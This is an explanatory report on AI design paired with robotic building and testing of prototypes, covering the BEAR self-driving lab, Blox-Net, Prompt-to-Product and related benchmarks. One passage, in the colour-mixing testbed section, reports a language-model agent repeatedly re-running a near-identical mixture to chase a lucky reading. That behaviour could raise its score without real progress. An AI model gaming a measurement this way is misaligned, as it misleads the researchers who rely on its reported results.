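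1 / 6,283 = 0.00016 millimeters

or roughly one five-hundredth of the width of a human hair. Nobody can machine a rotor that accurately to begin with. A technician typically spins it on a balancing machine, grinds a little metal off the heavy side and measures again.

MIT AeroAstro doesn't say why Fast and Fractured's rotor seized. The designed gap between the rotor and housing may have been too small, a supplier may have made a part slightly the wrong size, the housing may have warped as it heated, or the rotor may have been off-center or out of balance. Some contact between the blades and housing is normal in certain engines. Broski's *A New Experimental Facility for the Study of Blade Tip Rubs* describes housings with a soft lining that the blades are sometimes meant to cut into during the first run.

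Taking the engine apart could narrow down the cause. Rub marks all around both the rotor and the housing suggest the gap was too small everywhere. Marks all around the rotor but on only one side of the housing suggest the rotor was off-center or the housing had warped. Marks all around the housing but on only one side of the rotor suggest the rotor was bent or unbalanced. An AI engineer could probably interpret good photographs of the marks, but someone first has to dismantle the seized engine without adding new scratches.

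### Manufacturing as the slowest step

Spakovszky's main conclusion was that manufacturing set the pace, not design or analysis. The schedule fits this, since the teams had initial designs after a week but full engines took until as late as May. Supplier problems delayed Fast and Fractured week after week.

But the evidence is thin. MIT AeroAstro doesn't break down how much time each team spent on design, machining, waiting and assembly, whereas RoboBuilder's researchers timed their handwork on one robot. The students presumably also had other classes once the January term ended, which would have stretched out the work after the sprint. Design and manufacturing delays are also hard to separate, since a design decision can make a part harder and slower to machine. Still, the organizers watched all the teams closely, and if they had wanted to make AI look good, they probably wouldn't have picked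 a bottleneck that it did little to relieve.

Robots could shorten only part of the manufacturing time, because much of it is spent waiting. Suppose a supplier takes three weeks to deliver a rotor but only ten hours to machine it. A robot that halved the machining time would save five hours. If the first test shows that the rotor needs a different shape, the new order goes to the back of the queue, and the second version arrives six weeks after the first order. In a four-week sprint, the team would get only one try, however quickly its AI could redesign the part.

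AI models can find suppliers and write to them, but they can't make a busy machine shop prioritize a one-off order from strangers. A company with a large budget could pay for priority or send its supplier regular work, so this probably held the students back more than it would Prometheus.

Making the parts in-house avoids the queue but leaves the physical work to the team. Zhang and colleagues' group made its entire engine itself during its first year, aiming for 15 pounds of thrust. Members turned and milled tough alloys such as Inconel and titanium, bent sheet metal and tubes, and welded and brazed the combustor. A computer-controlled machine does the cutting by itself, but many of these parts needed several setups. Between setups, someone has to take the part out, clean off the chips, clamp it in a new position and find its exact location again. Any error in that location carries over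 into the finished part and may change the clearance around the rotor.

The group's year can't serve as a baseline for JARVIS, because the group built a smaller engine and made everything itself. But its plans for a second engine show what people learn from building the first. They include a housing that splits in two, which makes the engine easier to assemble.

An AI engineer could shorten the wait by designing around the parts and machines available, for example by choosing bearings that are in stock and shapes the workshop's own machines can cut. Someone would have to tell it what those are and make delivery time a requirement.

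### Technicians wanted

AI companies that develop robots also hire people to build prototypes. OpenAI has advertised for a technician in its robotics lab, and Physical Intelligence, which trains general-purpose AI models to control robots, did the same in April 2026. OpenAI's listing, *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics*, offers $225,000 to $295,000 plus equity and requires the technician to work on site five days a week. Its duties overlap heavily with those in Physical Intelligence's listing, *Robot Prototype Technician* (2026).

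| Work | OpenAI | Physical Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making parts | Fixtures, adapters and test equipment | 3D printing and machining |
| Assembly and wiring | Small batches of robots, bundles of wires, custom electronics | Mechanical and electrical assembly, soldering |
| Testing | Running experiments and collecting data | Functional tests with multimeters, oscilloscopes and other instruments |
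| Troubleshooting and repair | Mechanical and electrical faults, reworking parts after design changes | Motors, gearboxes, bearings, wiring, power supplies and sensors |
| Advising engineers | Pointing out risks and questioning assumptions | Suggesting changes that make robots easier to build and repair |

OpenAI's technician also looks after tools and stock. In August 2026 Physical Intelligence advertised a related job, *Prototype Engineer* (2026), which combines design with hands-on building. The engineer has to deal with problems such as worn parts, heat and badly routed cables, which tend to show up only once a machine is running.

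The adverts suggest that these companies, which would be among the first to know of a robot that could take over the whole job, had none ready. They are weaker evidence about individual tasks. A company would still need a technician if a robot could do most of the job but couldn't find a broken wire. It may also prefer a person for work that a robot could do, because making a few copies of a part rarely justifies setting up the robot. Adverts list what an employer hopes for and don't record how technicians spend their days or where a robot has been tried and failed. Hiring could also rise while robots take over some of the work, because a company that builds more robots needs more people to repair them.

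## A laboratory that prints, weighs and crushes parts on its own

Suppliers delayed the MIT students by weeks, and the students put their engines together by hand. A laboratory at Boston University avoids both problems, though only for much simpler products. Its machines print a small plastic structure and crush it, and its software uses the result to choose the next shape. The goal is a structure that absorbs as much energy as possible while it collapses, like the crumple zone of a car. This kind of setup is called a self-driving laboratory, and Keith Brown's group calls theirs the Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher, or BEAR.

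BEAR consists of five 3D printers, a robot arm that can reach all of them, a laboratory scale, and a press that records how hard it pushes and how far the part has shortened. *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (Gongora, Xu and colleagues, 2020) described the first version, when such laboratories existed in chemistry and biology but not in mechanical engineering.

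### One cycle, step by step

Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures*, describe how a later version of BEAR works:

1. The software picks a shape and a plastic for a free printer. It converts the shape into printer instructions and adjusts the flow of plastic so that the part comes out at its target weight.
2. The arm holds a camera over the printer's bed, and a neural network classifies the photo as clear or in need of cleaning. If there is debris, the arm picks up a scraper and scrapes the bed, up to ten times. If the bed still isn't clear, the software takes the printer out of service and alerts a person.
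3. The printer makes the part. The bed then heats up or cools down, depending on the plastic, so that the part comes off easily.
4. The arm moves the part to the scale. If the scale registers nothing, the arm goes back for the part, up to three times. A camera checks how the part is sitting, and the system discards any part that has landed badly.
5. The arm puts the part in the press, which squeezes it at 2 millimeters per minute until the plates almost meet or the force reaches 4,500 newtons, about the weight of 460 kilograms. This takes around ten minutes.
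6. The arm removes the crushed part and cleans the plates.
7. The software calculates the result and adds it to the data for the next choice. It excludes parts whose weight or height was more than 5% off target.

Little of this takes dexterity. The arm moves between a few fixed places, and cameras and the scale detect the most likely mistakes. A part can sit a few millimeters off-center on a flat plate and still be crushed properly, whereas the motor in the bracket example had to be within 0.15 millimeters of the pocket's center.

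BEAR typically tested about 50 parts a day, so each printer finished one roughly every 2.4 hours. Crushing 50 parts takes only about eight hours, which suggests that printing limited the daily output.

### How the software picks the next shape

The energy a part absorbs is the area under the curve of force *F* against displacement *D*, the distance by which the press has shortened it:

*U* = ∫ *F* d*D*

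A part that resists crushing with a steady force of 1,000 newtons over 20 millimeters absorbs 20 joules. A stiff part that shatters early absorbs little energy, and so does a soft part that never resists strongly. Crushing is difficult to simulate because the part's walls buckle and press against each other, and small printing defects affect where they give way.

The 2020 study used a shape called a crossed barrel, in which slanted hollow columns hold two round plates apart. Four numbers define each design: how many columns it has, how far they twist, their radius and their wall thickness. Even a few values for each number give hundreds of combinations, so the software needs a way to choose which to print.

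BEAR uses Bayesian optimization. A statistical model trained on all the results so far predicts how much energy each candidate design would absorb and how uncertain that prediction is. Predictions are more certain for designs similar to ones BEAR has already crushed. A rule then weighs the two numbers against each other. One common rule, expected improvement, scores each candidate by the average amount it would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

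Suppose the best part so far absorbed 40 joules, and the model makes these predictions for three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted energy (J) | Uncertainty (J) | Expected improvement (J) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 41 | 1 | 1.08 |
| B | 38 | 6 | 1.53 |
| C | 28 | 8 | 0.23 |

The last column comes from the formula

EI = (*μ* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), with *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*

where *μ* is the prediction, *σ* its uncertainty (as a standard deviation) and *b* the best result so far. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there.

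The rule picks B, even though its predicted result is worse than the current best, because B has a fair chance of a large gain and A would almost certainly bring only a small one. If B then absorbs only 33 joules, the model lowers its predictions for similar shapes, and the rule may pick A next. Another rule, maximum variance, would pick C because it always picks the candidate with the most uncertain prediction. This is useful early on, when the model has little information about most of the designs.

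### How many tests this saved

To measure the benefit, Gongora and colleagues first had BEAR search without any guidance. It tested three copies of each of 600 designs spread across a grid, for 1,800 tests. The copies were necessary because prints of the same design vary. When BEAR printed and crushed one design 240 times, the standard deviation of the absorbed energy was 12.8% of the average.

The researchers then ran six guided campaigns of 100 tests each and crushed ten copies of the best design from each campaign. Five of the six designs beat the best one from the grid, which had used 1,800 tests. In another campaign, with the printers working in parallel, BEAR matched the grid's result after 32 tests in 12 hours and beat it after 64 tests in 24 hours. The paper's headline figure, an almost 60-fold reduction in the number of tests, comes from dividing 1,800 by 32.

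That figure overstates the method's advantage, because few engineers would test every design on a grid three times. Counted in designs instead of tests, the reduction is about 19-fold. A later review from Brown's group, *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a median 6-fold reduction across published comparisons, most of them with random search. It also reports that, for the same number of tests, BEAR's guided search found structures only about 1.2 times as tough as those from the comparison search.

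Experienced people are harder to outperform than a grid. Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest between Bayesian optimization and 50 expert chemists to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimizer had overtaken them by the fifteenth. The review also found that the method's advantage usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable parameter, or 40 to 80 in total for a crossed barrel. A workshop that plans to build three prototypes would not reach that point, so it would depend on the engineer's prior knowledge, whether the engineer is a person or an AI.

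### 25,000 crushed parts

From 2021, BEAR worked on a harder problem. The new shapes were tubes with wavy, twisted walls. Each shape was defined by 11 numbers, and the software could choose among seven plastics. Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024) put the number of possible designs in the trillions in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*.

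The score changed too. Padding has to absorb energy without pushing back hard enough to damage what it protects, so the team measured energy-absorbing efficiency:

*K*ₛ = (1/*σ*ₜ) ∫ *σ* d*ε*, from *ε* = 0 to *ε*ₜ

Here *σ* is the stress (force per unit area), *ε* is the fraction of its height by which the part has shortened, *σ*ₜ is the highest stress the protected object can take, and *ε*ₜ is the value of *ε* at which the stress first exceeds that limit. Suppose a pad 20 millimeters tall must never push back with more than 1,000 newtons. It could absorb at most 20 joules, which would require pushing back with exactly 1,000 newtons until it was completely flat. If it absorbs 15 joules before exceeding the limit, its efficiency is 75%.

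The BEAR laboratory ran 25,387 experiments over nearly two years, and was running experiments about 60% of that time. In January 2023, a part made of PLA, the most common 3D-printing plastic, reached an energy-absorbing efficiency of 75.2%. The best figure in earlier literature was 71.8%, for balsa wood, and 3D-printed structures had typically stayed below 50%.

The 75.2% was a single measurement, and the highest of thousands of noisy measurements is likely to overstate a design's true performance. Further copies of the same design averaged 73.1%, and 15 copies of another design averaged 73.3%. The lead over balsa is therefore closer to 1.5 percentage points than 3.4, but the improvement over other printed structures is large either way.

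### What people still did

People chose the family of shapes and made it easy for the machines to handle. The printers could build each tube's wall by extruding plastic continuously, and every tube was at least slightly wider at the top, which helped the arm remove it.

They also changed the search as it went along. Snapp and colleagues write that large jumps in the best score usually came either from luck or from a human intervention, and they single out three interventions:

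- BEAR had been judging every part at one fixed stress limit. The team had it look for the limit that suited each part best, and the top score rose from 45% to 55%.
- Many parts made of stiffer plastics were failing the height check although their weight was right. The team worked out that BEAR was heating the bed to loosen them, which left them soft enough for the arm to deform. After the team let these parts cool first, the top score rose from 60% to 68%.
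- The model kept underestimating the best designs. The team retrained it using only data from similar designs, and the score went from 70.6% to the record.

BEAR kept running experiments throughout, so it might have made some of these gains anyway. But the second problem shows that its automatic checks were limited. The software could detect that a part was too short, but people had to find out that the robot had squashed it.

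| Physical step | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Making parts | The printers; people loaded the plastic and replaced worn tape on the beds |
| Fetching and loading | The robot arm |
| Assembly, wiring and fastening | Not needed |
| Setting up the test | The robot arm |
| Running the test | The press |
| Judging the result | Software; people also checked for print defects every day |
| Working out why something failed | People |
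| Resetting | The robot arm; people cleaned the beds it couldn't clear |
| Repair | People |

The campaign used 109 rolls of plastic, about one for every 230 parts. After loading a new roll, BEAR's operators had to print and crush a solid cylinder to measure the material, then print calibration parts until their weight was right. In the acknowledgments of the thesis *Discovering tough and impact-resistant structures using a self-driving lab*, Snapp (2024) thanks four students for keeping BEAR running during their summers there. The papers don't report how many hours this work took, so we can't tell from them how much labor BEAR saved per part. Still, nobody had to be present for each test, whereas every RoboBuilder robot took a person nearly two hours.

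### Why one-piece parts are easy to automate

BEAR could complete the loop largely because each product was a single printed part that came off the printer ready to test and needed no assembly. Each part also started in a known place, on one of five printer beds, so the arm didn't have to search for it. The test produced a number that software could compare with earlier results. Because the press destroyed the part, nobody had to take it apart or restore it for another trial.

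Only 13,250 of BEAR's 25,387 experiments (52%) produced valid data, but the rest used little more than plastic and machine time, and they helped the software learn which shapes wouldn't print. Failures would matter more in an assembled product, which needs every part to work. If each of five parts had the same 52% chance of being usable, all five would come out right on the first try only about 4% of the time. Ordinary parts should print more reliably than BEAR's experimental shapes, but a person or machine would still have to inspect them and replace the bad ones before assembly.

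BEAR could print the motor bracket and measure how much force crushes it. It couldn't test whether the motor fits in the pocket or stays straight under load, because both tests require a second part.

Even small changes to the job meant people had to do some of the work by hand. Snapp's thesis describes a project with outside researchers who print foam by letting a thread of molten plastic coil as it falls. BEAR printed, weighed and crushed the samples as usual. But to compare the printed foam with packing foam and foam from a child's car seat, someone had to cut samples of the other two foams, weigh them and carry them to the press. A person also measured the thickness of each layer in a printed cube by cutting off one layer at a time with wire cutters and measuring what was left.

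Other self-driving laboratories have the same limitation. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Building Labs* that existing ones can run only the procedures their builders planned for, and that adapting them takes extensive manual engineering. Given a scientific goal, their system designs the laboratory's layout, a simulated copy of it, the robots' skills and the sequence of work. They tried it on a real synthesis of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals. If it also worked for mechanical tests, it could remove some of the setup work that makes robots uneconomical for a handful of prototypes.

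By 2025 Brown's group was turning BEAR into a shared facility. According to Stanton's *Reimagining the Future of Materials Discovery*, the group was building a web interface for outside researchers to request experiments, and had developed a language-model agent that answers questions about the data and proposes new tests. Algorithms from a group at Cornell University had already helped find structures that absorb 55 joules per gram, up from 26. Outside researchers can now contribute better search methods, but their experiments are still limited to parts that BEAR can print and crush.

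### A language model in place of the optimizer

Aldair Gongora, who developed the first version of BEAR, has since worked on comparing Bayesian optimization with a language model. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a small laboratory that mixes colors. A commercial robot dispenses red, yellow and blue food coloring and water into a well, always 250 microliters in total. An instrument then measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The task is to match the readings of a target mixture.

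The language model was Claude Opus 5, which is older than the Opus 5.5 that designed some of RoboBuilder's robots. It worked as a coding agent and chose each mixture based on all the results so far. The prompt called the liquids and readings *x* and *y* and didn't mention color, so the agent couldn't use what it knew about dyes. Each method had 48 attempts per target.

| Target | Attempts needed by Bayesian optimization | Attempts needed by the agent |
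| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent first tried an equal mixture of all four liquids, then each liquid alone. It then fitted curves to the readings and made small adjustments. It had access to Bayesian optimization software but never used it.

The results are promising for AI engineers because the agent chose its own methods and needed no one to tune an optimizer for the task. But each method ran only once per target, and the Bayesian optimizer had to start with 12 random mixtures, while the agent started with five informative ones it chose itself. The agent took 11 fewer attempts on each of the first two targets, and the difference in starting mixtures could account for seven of those. On target 2, the Bayesian optimizer also found the closer match, although it took longer to get within the instrument's margin of error.

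The agent took an average of 19 seconds to choose a mixture, compared with 16 for the optimizer. Dispensing and measuring took about four and a half minutes, so a few extra seconds of computation are worthwhile if they save even one physical trial. The agent's model use cost $20.83 for all three targets.

The experiment also showed two weaknesses of judging by numbers alone. Once the agent had concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise, it kept repeating nearly the same mixture to get a better reading by chance, which could improve its score without improving the color. For target 2, both methods matched the target's readings within the margin of error, but their mixtures were different colors. The instrument measured only three wavelengths, so it missed a difference that a person could easily see.

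## Robot arms that assemble what an AI has designed

BEAR's products need no assembly because each is printed in one piece. Several research groups have gone further and built systems in which an AI designs an object from separate parts and a robot puts them together. Most of the objects are toy-like models made of blocks or bricks. The robots can build them largely because the software fits each design to what the robot can do.

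### Blox-Net: from one word to a block model

In *Blox-Net* (2024), Goldberg, Kondap and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, automated the steps from a single word, such as "giraffe", to a finished model of 3 to 10 blocks. The blocks are 3D-printed boxes and cylinders that simply rest on one another.

The designs come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images as well as text. To design a giraffe, it describes the animal's main features, gives each block a role, and lists where the blocks go and in what order. A simulator then drops the blocks into place one at a time. If one slips, GPT-4o gets two pictures and a note on which way the block moved, and has up to two rounds to correct the design. The system produces ten designs in 81 seconds, and GPT-4o takes another minute to choose the best by comparing pictures.

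A design that stands up in simulation can still be too delicate for a robot to build. If two blocks are meant to stand almost touching and the arm is 3 millimeters off, the second block lands on the first or knocks it over. So the software tries each block at 80 nearby points, up to 15 millimeters from its planned position. It discards the points where the block would fall or hit something, and moves the block to the average of the remaining points.

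Suppose a block stands 1 millimeter to the right of its neighbor, and the software tests shifts of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 millimeters, where positive means right. The two leftward shifts make the block hit its neighbor, and the 4-millimeter shift makes it tip off its support. The software averages the remaining two shifts, 0 and 2, and moves the block 1 millimeter to the right, which widens the gap to 2 millimeters. It can repeat this up to ten times for each block.

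Goldberg and colleagues tested these adjustments on a real robot arm by having it build five designs ten times each, with and without them. Every trial started with the blocks lying apart and the right way up.

| | Original design | Adjusted design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks placed correctly | 67.1% | 99.2% |
| Models completed | 14 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

Both cases used the same robot, which has a suction gripper, a wrist camera that locates and measures the blocks from above, and force sensing. It lowers each block until it detects contact, then lets go. If a block has to stand on a different face, the arm sets it in a right-angled bracket and picks it up again from another side.

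In a second test, the arm also reset the blocks after each build. It photographed the finished model, then pressed on a tilting plate underneath to tip the blocks back into their tray. The arm completed 59 of 60 models, and nobody touched anything during assembly. Between runs, however, people had to move blocks that had landed on top of each other, too close together or outside the tray, or that the arm had failed to turn over. They moved 7% of the blocks for a three-block letter U and 34% for a ten-block shelf, which for the shelf is three to four blocks per run on average.

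Even 99.2% per block would be too low for larger products. The median RoboBuilder design that passed in simulation has 114 pieces. If a robot placed each one with that reliability and nobody corrected its mistakes, only

0.992¹¹⁴ ≈ 40%

of the builds would be free of errors. Many of those pieces are also much harder to fit than a block that only has to rest on another.

Blox-Net's designs only have to stand up and look like the intended object, and they often don't look like it. Given a picture of a finished design and five possible names, GPT-4o ranked the correct name first 63.5% of the time. GPT-4o also created the designs, so people might find them harder or easier to recognize than it did.

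### IDfRA: revising the design after a simulated build

Blox-Net finalizes the design before the arm starts work, while *IDfRA* (2025), by Khendry, Margadji and Pattinson at the University of Cambridge, revises it after each build. Their system starts with one Blox-Net design, without the corrections for stability. An arm builds it, and GPT-4o judges the result from an animation of the build and a list of any missing blocks. It comments on whether the structure is stable and resembles its subject, and suggests changes. Another copy of GPT-4o then revises the plan. After ten rounds, a final comparison picks the best version.

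All ten rounds take place in simulation, so the system hasn't yet learned anything from a physical build. The simulated arm completed 52 of 60 builds across six designs. Some failures came from the order and path of the movements. For example, the arm knocked over a giraffe's neck while placing its tail, because the software didn't check for collisions.

A real arm with a suction gripper and a depth camera then built four of the finished designs from printed blocks, with no changes to the plans. Khendry and colleagues don't report how many attempts this took or what people did between them. The four builds show that the plans can work on a real robot, but not how often they do.

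The judge also sometimes approved structures that would fall over. The researchers didn't trust models like it with precise physical judgments, so they compared the ten versions of each design by eye. On average, the revisions kept the design as good or made it better, though some made it worse. In a survey, 100 people preferred IDfRA's final designs to Blox-Net's 54% of the time, so ten rounds of revision brought at most a small improvement in how the designs looked.

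Nehme and colleagues reviewed the earlier brick and block systems, including Blox-Net and IDfRA, and found that none used real-world results to correct the design or the simulator. RoboBuilder did, but people did the building.

### Prompt-to-Product: two arms and LEGO bricks

Loose blocks can't form much of an overhang. LEGO bricks grip each other, which allows larger and more varied models, but the robot has to press each one into place without breaking what it has already built. *Prompt-to-Product* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used two robot arms at Carnegie Mellon University to do this.

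A language model called BrickGPT writes the design as text, one brick at a time, giving each brick's size and coordinates. Software rejects a brick if it isn't one of eight rectangular types or if it overlaps another. Once the design is complete, the software calculates whether it would hold together. It looks for a set of forces that keeps every brick in balance while relying as little as possible on friction between the bricks. Each balanced brick then gets a stability score

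*s* = (*F* − *D*) / *F*

where *F* is the most friction a connection can provide, which the researchers measured, and *D* is the most that any of the brick's connections needs. If a connection can provide 1 newton and needs 0.7, the score is 0.3. If it needs 1.2 newtons, the brick will come loose and scores zero. BrickGPT then goes back to the last stable part of the design and continues from there.

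A model that is stable when finished may still collapse during assembly. The software finds a safe building order much as von Arx and colleagues' tool does, by taking the finished design apart one brick at a time. At each step it checks that the robot's tool has room, that the remaining bricks stand on their own, and that they can withstand the robot's push, which it represents as an extra 1-kilogram brick. If the structure would give way, the second arm holds it in place, and the software represents this support as a brick weighing minus 1 kilogram.

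The end effector handles only bricks. It snaps onto the studs on top of a brick, and studs on its own side let it hold another from below. Two of the researchers had helped develop the basic approach in *A Lightweight and Transferable Design for Robust LEGO Manipulation* (2023), where a purpose-built tool let ordinary industrial arms pick up bricks and press them into place without complicated finger movements. The newer tool also has a small camera inside, and software uses its images to align the tool with the studs and check whether it has released a brick. Force sensors limit how hard the arms press, and two outside cameras are used to compare the model with a picture of how it should look at that point.

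| Model | Bricks | Earlier two-arm system | Prompt-to-Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faucet | 14 | 1 of 5 attempts | 1 of 1 |
| Guitar | 24 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Fish | 29 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Vessel | 36 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

The perfect record is less impressive than it looks because Liu and colleagues count a build as a success even if a person had to fix failures along the way, as long as nobody had to restart it. When the cameras detect a failure, the robots pause for a person to fix it, then continue. The paper doesn't report how often people stepped in. The earlier system couldn't pause for help, so any failure meant starting again. On the fish, it placed an average of about eight bricks before failing.

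The comparison therefore can't show that the new robots place bricks more reliably. It does suggest that detecting a failure early helps even if the robot can't repair it, because a technician can then fix one brick instead of rebuilding the whole model.

The software found a design that the robots could build for 24 of 36 requests when it generated eight designs at once, but for only seven requests when it made a single attempt at each. People could have built some of the rejected designs. In a study with 21 participants, people who made up their own requests, such as a five-wheeled car, generally preferred the models they had designed themselves. They favored the robots for building many models but slightly preferred to build a single one by hand, which took them from under two minutes to over seven. They had seen the robots only on video or in simulation, and Liu and colleagues don't give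 the robots' building times.

### Words to World: structures that have to do something

A prototype has to work, not just look right. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) includes a functional LEGO task among its 11 tests. The paper presents the tests as a measure of how AI models act in real physical environments, but the robots in the LEGO tasks are simulated.

The model gets a goal, some fixed objects in the workspace and a stock of parts. The goal might be to support a load, keep a passage open, catch a falling object or make a mechanism respond to a press. The model can read a manual for each part, but has no building instructions or example to copy. It tells two simulated arms where to move and when to open or close their grippers, and inspects the result through wrist cameras and a video that circles the structure. It has to decide when the structure is finished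 without seeing a score.

A separate program then removes the arms' support and tests a copy of the structure, for instance by adding a load, hitting it or changing the direction of gravity. Each task has up to four requirements, and the structure has to meet all of them.

Dai and colleagues tested each model with one or more harnesses, the software that passes a model's commands to the robot and returns the results. In a second task, the model had to copy a given structure. Every brick had to be within 3 millimeters and 10 degrees of its target, with the right studs connected.

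| Model and harness | Functional task | Copying a structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Pi | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Pi | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 50% | 25% |

These percentages are rough because each combination had only 10 to 30 cases per task. They also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% on the functional task with Hermes but 20% with another harness, Factory Droid.

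All five combinations did better when they could choose the design. A model that has trouble attaching a brick from below can choose a structure that doesn't require it, and a wide stack may support a load even if it is slightly crooked. The two tasks have different goals and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much this freedom helps, but it is consistent with Blox-Net's result that a robot can build much more reliably if the design allows for its errors.

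Copying failed largely because the models couldn't detect small errors. Bricks that looked attached often only overlapped, and extra camera views didn't solve the problem. In one case, Opus 5 detected that the base brick had moved and turned upside down. It put the brick back in position, still upside down, and built more layers on top. GPT-6 Astra did better in another case, when it retrieved a fallen support brick, changed the spacing and resumed building.

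Using two arms at once caused more trouble. It failed in seven of the 15 cases where a model tried it, most often because one arm didn't steady or align the object while the other worked on it.

### Impromptu: a circuit on a breadboard

Four undergraduates at Rutgers University applied the same idea to electronics. Their system, Impromptu, takes a written description of a circuit and, according to the Rutgers School of Engineering, produces the assembled circuit in about two minutes. The students had a budget of $300.

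In one student project, language-model agents design a circuit, and a program called SPICE simulates its voltages and currents. A gantry, a machine that moves a tool along straight rails, then places the components and connections on a breadboard. A breadboard is a plastic board with a grid of holes, and metal clips inside it connect the parts without solder. The students' supervisor's laboratory, the Swarm Intelligence Lab, reports in *From Natural-Language Prompts to Physical Circuits* that they presented the work at a 2026 IEEE symposium. Neither account lists the components the gantry can place, or reports how many circuits it built and how many worked.

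The only check in the two accounts takes place before assembly, although Rutgers describes the hardware as "its own troubleshooter". SPICE can detect mistakes in the design but not in the gantry's assembly of it. Suppose a circuit connects two equal resistors in series across 5 volts, so the point between them should be at 2.5 volts. If one leg of the lower resistor misses its hole, no current flows and that point is at 5 volts, but the simulation still gives 2.5. A voltmeter would reveal the error immediately, and a computer can read a voltmeter, so this check should be much easier to automate than judging a brick from a photograph.

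Impromptu assembles circuits only on breadboards, and the students describe real circuit boards as a future goal. A breadboard is good enough for many first tests, but its contacts can work loose and its metal strips interfere with fast signals. It would therefore be a poor way to test radios like those Prometheus says its tools have designed.

### Changing the design to suit the robot

The systems that built real objects all kept the physical work simple in similar ways.

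| System | Parts | How the parts join | How the robot finds the right place | People's reported handwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blox-Net | Printed boxes and cylinders | They rest on each other | Camera above a tray, then contact force | Moving blocks between runs |
| IDfRA | Printed boxes and cylinders | They rest on each other | Depth camera | Not reported |
| Prompt-to-Product | Eight types of brick | Studs | Known brick layout, corrected by a camera in the tool | Fixing failures during builds |
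| Impromptu | Electronic components | Clips in a breadboard | Regular grid of holes | Not reported |

None of these robots has to tighten a screw, glue a joint or solder a wire. Someone also has to prepare the parts before the first run, for instance by printing blocks or loading components, and the researchers say little about that work.

MIT has used the same approach for furniture. The Robot Report describes a robot arm that takes a spoken request and builds stools, shelves and chairs from modular pieces in as little as five minutes. The pieces join with magnets, which can pull a part into line over the last few millimeters. *Robot, make me a chair* (Zewe, 2025) describes a related system in which the user can also ask for changes, such as panels on the seat.

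Engineers have long designed products around the machines that assemble them. Goldberg and colleagues recount that design for assembly became a formal method in the early 1980s, and that engineers later extended it to robots. But people had to make the design changes themselves, which is hard to justify for a few prototypes. Blox-Net's software makes these changes automatically. In the motor bracket example, a fixture and a robot program took 40 hours, while changing a dimension in a design file might take an AI engineer a few seconds.

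The bracket shows how much this could achieve. The motor has to be within 0.15 millimeters of the pocket's center, but the AI engineer could add a sloped rim that widens the mouth of the pocket by 1.5 millimeters on every side. The motor could then start up to

0.15 + 1.5 = 1.65 millimeters

off-center and still slide in, provided the gripper gives way a little as the slope pushes the motor sideways. That is enough for a robot with an error of 1 millimeter, and the motor still fits just as closely once it is in. A clip could replace the two screws, and a plug could replace the soldered wires.

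Some of these changes would affect what the test measures. For example, a printed clip might soften and let go of a hot motor that screws would have held. If the product will use screws, the test would show a weakness in the clip but little about the product, and someone would eventually have to build and test the version with screws. The sloped rim is a better change because it can stay in the final design.

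Other dimensions can't be changed as freely. A jet engine's designer, for example, can't widen the gap around the rotor just to make assembly easier. Many prototypes also contain bought-in parts, such as motors and sensors, whose shapes the AI engineer can't change.

Restricting the parts can also make the design worse. Blocks can only roughly represent a giraffe, and for a third of requests, Prompt-to-Product produced nothing its robots could build.

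An AI engineer could probably design rigid parts so that a robot needs much less dexterity to join them, as long as the AI controls the shape of at least one part and the joint has room for a guide. Design changes help less with loose wires, which bend differently each time, and with repairs, which involve unplanned faults such as a stripped screw or a blob of plastic in a pocket. For these tasks the robot needs more skill, which developers of general-purpose robot models hope to provide.

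## General-purpose robot models on hands, grippers and factory lines

Developers of general-purpose robot models are trying to make robots more adaptable, so that engineers don't have to tailor designs to them as much. They train one neural network on many tasks, and often on several kinds of robot, hoping it can handle objects and jobs nobody has programmed it for. If this worked well enough, an AI engineer could design a bracket to suit its motor without also having to make the bracket easy for a robot to handle.

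Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, is a useful case because the company published success rates for eleven tasks. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, found that Google DeepMind was the only company, compared with Physical Intelligence, Figure, Tesla and Unitree, to put absolute success rates for each task on its launch page.

### A planner and a model that moves the robot

Gemini Robotics 2 divides the work between a planner and a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), as observing the room, working out the steps of a task and tracking progress until the task is done. For each step, the planner sends a short instruction to the VLA, which moves the robot.

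To fit the motor into its bracket, ER 2 might have the VLA put the bracket in a holder, pick up the motor, and then push the motor into the pocket. If the motor slips out of the gripper, ER 2 can repeat that step without starting over. Developers can also let ER 2 call other software, including functions they write themselves (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). One such function could switch on a test bench, so an AI engineer could in principle hand ER 2 a whole build-and-test job.

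The planner often misjudges how far a task has progressed. Google's researchers divided progress on tasks into five levels and asked ER 2 to pick the right one for each frame of a video. It was right 57.4% of the time. Other leading models scored between 37% and 46%, and random guessing would give 20%.

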